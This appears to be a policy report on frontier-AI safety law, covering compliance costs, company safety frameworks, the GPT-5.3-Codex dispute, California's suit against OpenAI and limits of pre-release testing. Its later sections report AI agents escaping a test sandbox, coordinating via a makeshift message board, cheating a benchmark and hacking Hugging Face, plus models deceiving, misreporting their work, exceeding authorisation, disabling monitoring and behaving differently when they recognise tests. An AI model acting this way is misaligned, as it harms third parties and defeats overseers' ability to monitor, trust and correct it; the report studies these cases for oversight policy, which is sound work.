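The $82 million is revenue, and a company that sells nothing also avoids the expense of serving customers. If that expense is half of revenue, the loss is $41 million. The company can use the idle chips for research, which reduces the loss further.

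The cost also depends on whether sales are lost or only postponed. If every later model slips by 30 days as well, the company earns much the same money a month later, but if the next model arrives on its original date, the company loses a month of the delayed model's sales. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, so a 30-day wait would have taken more than 40% of that model's time as the company's newest. A rival's launch during the wait could do more lasting damage, because business customers who switch to the rival's model may not come back.

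The true figure could be well below $82 million or somewhat above it. Even a tenth of $82 million would be several times all the other costs in the example combined.

### How often does a rule make a company wait?

Delay makes up most of the total cost only if a law causes it. The laws in California, New York and the EU do not make developers wait for a model to be approved, and neither would the federal rule proposed in 2024 have done so. The 30 days that President Trump asked for in June 2026 are voluntary.

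A law can still slow a release indirectly. A developer may have to retest a model because its own framework, now binding, requires it. It may have to wait for an external evaluator under the EU's code, or its lawyers may want another week to review the documents. If a new law made the developer in the earlier example test for four weeks instead of one, the developer would at first lose three weeks of sales, or $58 million at the assumed rate. It could later avoid most of this loss by starting its tests earlier in training, as Anthropic already does.

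There are no good figures on how often such delays happen. In the example, a 30-day delay costs $82 million and documentation costs $562,000, so delay has the higher expected cost if the law holds up more than about one release in 146 (0.7%) for 30 days.

Some delays would happen even without a legal duty. No law made OpenAI hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, so a law requiring the same decision would have added nothing to the cost.

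For a careful developer under the state laws, then, the largest certain cost is staff time, which is tiny compared with the leading companies' revenue. In Europe, legal exposure may well be larger. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. If the chance of such a fine were 1% a year, the expected annual cost would be $3 million, more than five times the cost of documentation. A company that obeys the law should face a smaller chance than that, but it and the regulator could disagree in good faith about what counts as "state of the art" testing. The federal rule proposed in 2024 carried a maximum fine of $10,000 and a possible year in prison, according to Mayer Brown (2024).

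A testing duty could cost developers much more if legislatures gave officials the power to delay a model's release. The Future Society assumed that a strict external evaluation takes up to three months and that 90% of the largest models would fail the first one and need a second, which implies an average of 5.7 months of evaluation per model. Parliament's draft required compliance before release, so if none of this work could overlap with development, the delay would cost $475 million at the rate in the example. The Future Society estimated the cost of the same evaluation at €410,201.

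Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that compliance would be a small fraction of development costs, because companies already assess risks when they plan a large training run. This is plausible for his first proposed steps, which are notifying the government and sharing those assessments. He also foresees regulators who approve training runs and releases and can demand more tests. Under that system, the cost would depend mostly on how fast the regulators worked.

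### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a smaller company

Writing a safety framework takes about as long for a company with 200 employees as for one with 20,000. The table shows how a documentation cost of $562,000 would affect companies of different sizes.

| Revenue | Documentation as a share |
|---|---|
| $33.24 billion (Anthropic, first nine months of 2026) | 0.0017% |
| $500 million | 0.11% |
| $50 million | 1.1% |
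| $5 million | 11% |

The Future Society's estimate has the same pattern. The largest model it covers costs 33 times as much to build as the smallest but only 1.7 times as much to bring into compliance, so compliance costs are 19 times larger as a share of spending for the smallest model.

This part of the start-ups' objection to SB 1047 is sound, and thresholds are the usual answer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that legislators worried about barriers to competition could use a threshold based on the cost of computation to limit regulation to capital-intensive models. The revenue thresholds in California and New York already exempt a company with $50 million in sales from the heavy duties. The EU's testing duty depends on the model rather than the developer's revenue, so smaller companies are more exposed to it.

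A legal threshold based on spending can discourage safety testing if the tests count toward it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, including safety tests. Otherwise, a company that had spent $98 million on a model and planned $3 million of tests would cross a $100 million threshold because of the tests, and could avoid the law by cancelling them. Since a company could label ordinary research as safety work, the paper also proposes that developers justify each exclusion in a report that an auditor can check. This would add paperwork, though only for companies near or above the threshold.

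A 30-day delay costs a developer of any size 8.2% of a model's first-year sales, so unlike paperwork, it takes no larger a share of revenue from a small developer than from a large one. The small developer may still be less able to bear the loss. Google can cover a month's wait from its advertising income, while a start-up with one product and three months of cash would spend a third of that cash before its first customer paid.

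## Does legal force lead to better testing or weaker promises?

California and, from January 2027, New York require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves. The state can sue a developer for breaking any precise promise in its framework, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

Suppose one developer commits in its framework to running an uplift trial with 100 people before each major release, while a competitor commits only to "appropriate evaluations". Ten people drop out of the first developer's trial, and it goes ahead with the other 90. The competitor runs a trial with 20. Only the first developer has broken its commitment, although it tested four and a half times as many people.

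The first developer's lawyers would probably want the next version to promise "a trial of adequate size". The company could keep recruiting 100 people, so its testing would not get worse immediately. But outsiders would no longer have a number to check, and the company could later cut the trial to 20 people without clearly breaking a promise.

### Penalties and insiders

SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance and its protection for staff who report dangers push the other way. Staff can see things that outsiders can't, such as whether anyone turned a safeguard on. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) advised developers that they might have to revise their employment agreements and internal reporting channels. Another law firm, Steptoe, warned that violations could also lose a company public goodwill.

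Both provisions work much better when the framework is precise. An engineer who knows that a trial had 20 people instead of the promised 100 can report that fact, but if the company promised only "appropriate evaluations", the engineer can offer little more than an opinion that the testing fell short.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to explain much, since a 30-day delay cost $82 million in the earlier example. A company that cared only about money would break its promise and pay the fine, so it would have little need to weaken the promise beforehand. If companies do write frameworks that promise less because of the law, they are probably more worried about bad publicity and Europe's much larger fines than about California's.

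### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began in the law's sixth week. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes as the most capable coding agent to date. *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had finally pulled ahead in AI coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework.

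OpenAI gave the model that rating as a precaution. In simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the High level.

Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that the framework requires "misalignment safeguards" for a model with High cyber abilities. These are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. To guard against misuse by people, OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity.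 But the Midas Project saw no sign of the misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the text was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the system card. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company said its tests and experts had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxy measures.

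The system card has evidence for both sides. The outside evaluator Irregular tested the model on attacks that require planning over several stages, and the model solved none of them, which supports OpenAI. But OpenAI also wrote that the network simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", though an improvement may still fall short of the level that matters. Apollo Research found low rates of covert misbehaviour, but when it instructed the model to attempt sabotage, the model scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo cautioned that such gains may weaken any safety argument that relies mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's defence was such an argument.

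OpenAI also applied two different burdens of proof. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because the tests had not demonstrated it. If it had used the first, more cautious rule for both, it would probably have had to add the safeguards even on its own reading.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. This is a strong point, because OpenAI could have published the narrower rule with a justification and then released the model lawfully. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

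How courts treat ambiguity would affect how every developer writes its framework. Unclear wording protects a developer that may choose the most convenient reading after the fact, but precise wording is safer if courts read ambiguity against the company that wrote it. No court has decided this. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since.

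### One framework for the law and another for the company

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had guided its decisions since 2023, would remain voluntary because Anthropic wanted it to describe best practice, even where this goes beyond legal requirements or differs from them.

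In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a survey for the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that the compliance framework is much weaker than the policy because it defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The Midas Project wants tougher rules and is itself the source of the accusation against OpenAI. Because its survey collects failures and leaves out improvements, it is better evidence of how promises can fail than of how often they fail.

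In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the policy's central promise to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher quotes two explanations from inside the company. Jared Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that policy had created great pressure to declare that models lacked the abilities that would trigger a pause. He does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure.

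Neither explanation includes legal liability, but Karnofsky's concern would also apply to a binding promise, and it goes beyond vague wording. A company that keeps a strict promise on paper has a reason to interpret its test results generously, which could make the tests less reliable.

Two months before it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic wrote that under SB 53 safety commitments could not be "abandoned quietly". It dropped the promise publicly and gave reasons. SB 53 did not prevent this because the promise was in the voluntary document. Even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have dropped it in much the same way.

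OpenAI split its rules in a similar way on 28 May 2026. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). It designed the new *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements". This document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's code of practice.

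The new framework is firmer on testing than one might expect. Under it, covered models undergo evaluations before deployment, and OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. It also covers loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of this risk.

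But OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable, and it says only that it "may" consult outside experts. Its levels for loss of control are "exploratory", except those for a model that improves itself. It has no levels for harmful manipulation, because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

The framework also doesn't tie specific safeguards to levels of risk. OpenAI says it "tailors" its measures to the model and its method of release. The February dispute arose because the Preparedness Framework did tie a High rating to specific safeguards. Critics have no such rule to cite in the new framework. The state could still argue that both documents bind OpenAI, since the new one says they "together describe OpenAI's practices". OpenAI could answer that it named only one of them as its framework under SB 53.

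### Google, xAI and the value of a number

Gallagher does not report that Google rewrote its framework, but does describe a dispute over its use. Google promises to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model for hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

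Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations therefore still applied. It later said further tests had confirmed the update was safe, but did not say what they found. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but unproven. On almost any reading, Google's wording would require new tests after a jump of more than 50 percentage points, but Google says it ran some, so the complaint is really about publishing the results.

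xAI had made a promise that was much easier to check. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, it undertook not to deploy any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could identify the apparent breach because xAI had published a number. A framework that promised "acceptable honesty" would have spared xAI the criticism.

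### Did the promises get weaker?

The table shows the main changes to the three leading developers' rules since SB 53 passed.

| Developer | Change | Effect on its promises | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, shortly before SB 53 took effect | Separate compliance framework for the law | Tighter in law, but more detailed promises remain voluntary | Its own policy can differ from legal requirements |
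| Anthropic, February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause | Looser | Competitors would not pause |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Requires misalignment safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy | Looser, unless OpenAI always meant this | The original wording was ambiguous |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Separate governance framework for the law | Tighter on tests before release, looser on specific safeguards | To explain how it meets legal requirements |
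| OpenAI, after July 2026 | Safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour | Tighter | The Hugging Face incident |
| Google DeepMind, February 2026 | No rewriting recorded; applies old evaluations to an updated model | Looser in practice, if the model was new | The update ran on a model it had already tested |

The prediction that binding frameworks would be less specific fits Anthropic and OpenAI fairly well. Both already had detailed policies and wrote another document for the law. But neither withdrew its detailed policies, and there is little sign that either tested less because of SB 53.

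The clearest example of a developer tightening its requirements had a cause besides legal pressure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes the company's stricter requirements to the Hugging Face incident and says that they slow its releases. OpenAI published this account two days after California sued it, so it had a legal reason to describe its precautions fully.

### The missing risk tiers

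In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of further violations, this time of the new framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had not published the framework's risk tiers for GPT-5.6, its earlier preview, or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that it was confident it complied with SB 53 and that it shares its findings in system cards.

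The omission matters little for cybersecurity. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical under the Preparedness Framework, whose description of that level closely resembles Tier 3 in the new framework, so readers could work out the tier. The omission is more serious for loss of control. OpenAI reported tests for deception and for AI research by AI, which the new framework treats as part of the same danger, but it gave no overall rating.

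The framework's wording gives OpenAI some protection. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and does not explicitly promise to publish each tier. But it also says that it documents the results of its assessments in the report that SB 53 requires, and the law requires a public summary of those results. A court might therefore have to decide what "where appropriate and practicable" allows.

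OpenAI also decides when a model has reached one of its danger levels. In July, Fortune (2026) asked whether the models in the Hugging Face incident had met the Critical standard. Johnston thought they had, on a plain reading. OpenAI did not answer directly.

An audit would help with such factual disputes, but it could not strengthen a weak framework. Gallagher expects that an auditor would find Anthropic in compliance with its framework because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. The survey favors the accounting model, in which an expert board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. The policy analyst Dean Ball, however, has argued that AI changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, so SB 53's open wording may be a strength. The accounting model partly answers his objection, since the board could revise a standard without a new law. It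 would also remove a company's incentive to write a weak framework, because the company would no longer write the minimum standard.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under laws that would apply even if SB 53 did not exist. The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that unsafe testing created a public nuisance, legally defined as conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

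Bonta brought neither claim directly under SB 53, and neither IBTimes UK nor the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions that law. A breach of SB 53 could in principle still support the first claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers many kinds of unlawful practices.

The complaint contrasts OpenAI's safety promises with its record. Bonta writes that the company developed models that ignore instructions, cheat, deceive the systems monitoring them and attack third parties. He calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office says in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) that the attack was "entirely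 foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the state appears to be singling out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the incident, OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, including independent ones. If other developers have the same problem, that may weaken the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's statements about safety were true. No court has ruled on either claim.

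The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. A defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe as much as SB 53's maximum fine for one. But if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, a million customers would bring the total to $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

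### Enforcing promises through consumer law

Consumer-protection law penalises deception on any subject, so it can give a voluntary promise legal force. It has no computation threshold, so it can cover frontier models that SB 53 misses. Florida, like California, has used consumer-protection law this way. Its Attorney General's Office has sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's trade practices law, alleging among other things that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

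Companies have the same incentive to be vague here, since a state can more easily prove a specific statement false. Consumer law may also discourage disclosure. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that in September OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". In October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a month later Bonta cited that report in his complaint. A cautious lawyer might advise the next company to publish less. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, and his office complains that the company has not answered its detailed questions. A company that says less may therefore still be sued.

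Bonta also has a binding agreement with OpenAI, which he signed before clearing the company's restructuring in 2025. It includes security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. This comes from a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI can revise its frameworks alone, but it would presumably need the state's consent to weaken that agreement.

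## Does testing before release catch the dangers?

A legal duty to run tests is worthwhile only if the tests find dangers while there is still time to act on them. Tests did this in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not.

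In internal tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond what users had authorised without asking them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was.

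Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping too soon. The two changes are probably related, since an agent that keeps trying when it hits an obstacle is also more likely to push past a limit. Jain said the right balance is difficult to find. A test of ability alone would have rated GPT-6.1 Astra an improvement. OpenAI saw the problem because it also tested the model's conduct and compared it with the previous model's.

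thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders can't tell whether the replacement had less of this fault or OpenAI had become more willing to accept it.

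### What a clean result proves

Testing can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it can't show that the model is unable to, because a model that did nothing dangerous in the test runs might still do so in others.

In a honeypot test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planted an off-limits target in some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, attacked the target in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never attacked it. OpenAI warned that this result did not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

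UK AISI then tried a different simulation of much the same situation. It gave the model a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets unrelated to the challenge. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. UK AISI reports that the model behaved this way more often than earlier OpenAI models, whereas OpenAI had found in its own tests that the model behaved better than its predecessor. Both findings can be correct, because the tests put the model in different situations. But a developer required to run only one of the tests could have chosen the one with a result of zero.

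Finding rare faults also takes many runs. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. At one failure in 1,000, a model that does a million tasks a day would still fail 1,000 times a day. This assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones.

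Testers can also underestimate a model's abilities. Most tests limit how much computing power an agent may use, and UK AISI found that raising the limit changes the measured capability. One developer's model could therefore look safer than an identical model from another developer just because it was tested with a lower limit.

The best reply is that a test can be useful without proving that a model is safe. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 past coding tasks, a monitoring program flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. A regulator could compare GPT-6 Astra's rate, roughly one flag per 1,600 tasks, with the next model's. The tasks came from OpenAI's own work rather than its customers', and the count includes only what the monitor noticed. But a developer can use such comparisons to find out whether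 a new model is worse than the last, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it was.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 4% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of 2%. If the next version behaves the same way in use but recognises 95% of the tests, they will measure 0.2%, a tenfold improvement.

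The most capable models now often show signs of recognising tests. In Apollo's tests at one setting, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo, which had three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness, and thezvi expects later Astra models to always recognise when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course.

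A model that believes it is in a simulation may also behave worse than it otherwise would. In UK AISI's hacking simulation, GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it had worked out that they were fake, the 12% overstates the danger. UK AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results, but gave a reason not to dismiss them: models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

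OpenAI's answer is to make the tests more like real work. The coding tasks in its simulation began as genuine requests from staff. When a judging program compared a real continuation with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

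This is good evidence that the improvement did not come only from recognizing the test, but it covers only cases where a model writes down that it recognizes one. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misconduct than earlier models' reasoning did.

### The Hugging Face incident

Tests before release can also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models on ExploitGym, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

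METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service they had turned into a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But their messages show that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got the answers, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the break-in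 could not have improved their scores.

The agents took four private code repositories and some internal data from Hugging Face, and gained administrator-level access to part of its systems. They also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI had several warnings. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this sequence:

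- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advised that they did not have to stop it.
- **5 July:** After heavy use by agents had put the shared service out of action, OpenAI took it offline and closed the gaps it had found. The leaders in charge of the response did not yet grasp that the agents had been communicating.
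- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the tests. The agents had a new message board the next day.
- **11 to 13 July:** The agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed an intrusion on 16 July.
- **19 July:** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, and a day later it linked this to Hugging Face.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be too favourable, since the company improved its monitors after learning of this behaviour. Still, it was already using such monitors on much of its other internal work, but not on these tests.

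The outside account has limits too. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. METR stands by its findings and says it disclosed any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of its judgments about the text.

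Other organisations besides OpenAI have lost control of tests. UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards against misuse disabled. A private cybersecurity tester reported a similar case, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. A law that sends more models to outside testers would therefore have to ensure that the testers can contain them, which adds to the cost.

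### When should a duty begin?

A duty triggered by public release would not have applied when the harm occurred. It would not have applied later either, because the model that caused most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, but a report on the customer version would not have had to cover how the model behaved inside OpenAI with its safeguards off.

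Simply requiring more tests of hacking ability would not have helped either, since OpenAI was running one at the time. The missing protections concerned how well OpenAI had isolated the agents, who was watching them, and who had to stop the work after a warning.

The 2023 White House promise to test covers only public releases, but frameworks under SB 53 must cover internal use, and some of SB 1047's duties would have begun before training.

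OpenAI now starts its safety reviews earlier, requiring one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. It trains frontier models without live internet access. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

These measures delayed training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and did not restart one large run until 28 August.

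They were also incomplete. In September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company again halted tool-using work with its most capable models. Bloomberg reported in mid-November that OpenAI had only recently resumed training them, after cutting off their internet access. Jain said in September that the company's safety standard is particularly high when it releases a model to users. That implies a lower standard for models used only inside the company, which is reasonable only if OpenAI can contain them.

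### What should a law ask for?

Zoe Lofgren opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that legislators should not require tests based on an immature science. The conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that her argument still has force. Government testing bodies from several countries met in Seoul in July 2026 and were still listing open questions about how to measure AI systems.

Tests also go out of date quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was also concerned that the model's training data might have included some of the test material, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. A law that specified ExploitBench would have required developers to keep using it.

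This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against any legal duty to test, because OpenAI's imperfect tests did find a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra serious enough to stop a launch.

Others conclude that a law should require more than tests. The Decoder reported that after the July incident, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of serious misbehaviour by AI agents. Investigators would find out which models and safeguards were involved, whether particular training had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

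METR's work at OpenAI could not settle all of this, because the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned remedies were outside its scope. A legal right of access would let investigators set their own scope. They would also no longer have to worry that a harsh report might keep them from being invited back.

A legal duty can also specify what developers must show and let them choose the tests. A law could require a developer to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe in its setting, before each new stage, starting with training, and to revise it when new evidence appears. UK AISI's definition of a safety case also covers training. The developer could replace tests that stopped being informative. The EU's AI Act already takes a similar approach, requiring evaluations that reflect the state of the art without listing them.

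The weakness of an open method is that a company can give a poor answer and believe it. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment before the incident, and the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. OpenAI would probably have called the environment secure in a safety case written in April 2026, and an outside reviewer might well have agreed. The duty to revise the safety case would have mattered more. An alert came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and the duty would have required OpenAI to explain why the tests were still safe to run, instead of leaving the decision to the staff on call.

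## Why does the United States still rely on pledges?

No federal law makes an AI developer test a frontier model before release or tell the government what its tests found. An executive order required developers to report their results from October 2023 until January 2025. Since then, federal policy has consisted of testing agreements, another executive order and an accord with six companies, all of which developers were free to decline. The most direct reason for this voluntary approach is that President Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, although some industry leaders have asked Washington for it. Congress has also not agreed on a bill.

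### A reporting duty that lasted less than 15 months

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, security and red-teaming results, but the order gave no one the power to stop a release. Most of the order concerned federal agencies, and the AGORA database of AI policies classes it as applying mainly to the government in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

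Presidents can issue executive orders without Congress and can revoke their predecessors' orders the same way. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have required companies to report every quarter.

The testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 stayed in effect, and other developers have since signed similar ones with CAISI. CAISI's position is not secure, because no statute establishes it. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would have established CAISI by statute and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

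Trump's next major step came in December 2025, when he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told his AI adviser to draft a federal policy that would override conflicting state laws. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, quotes him as saying that developers could not be expected to get "50 different approvals from 50 different states". None of the three state laws on frontier models requires a developer to get approval for a model.

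### The order of June 2026

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 changed the administration's approach. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials wanted to see such systems early. A draft order gave the government up to 90 days with them, and Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. He cancelled the signing after what *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and others. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

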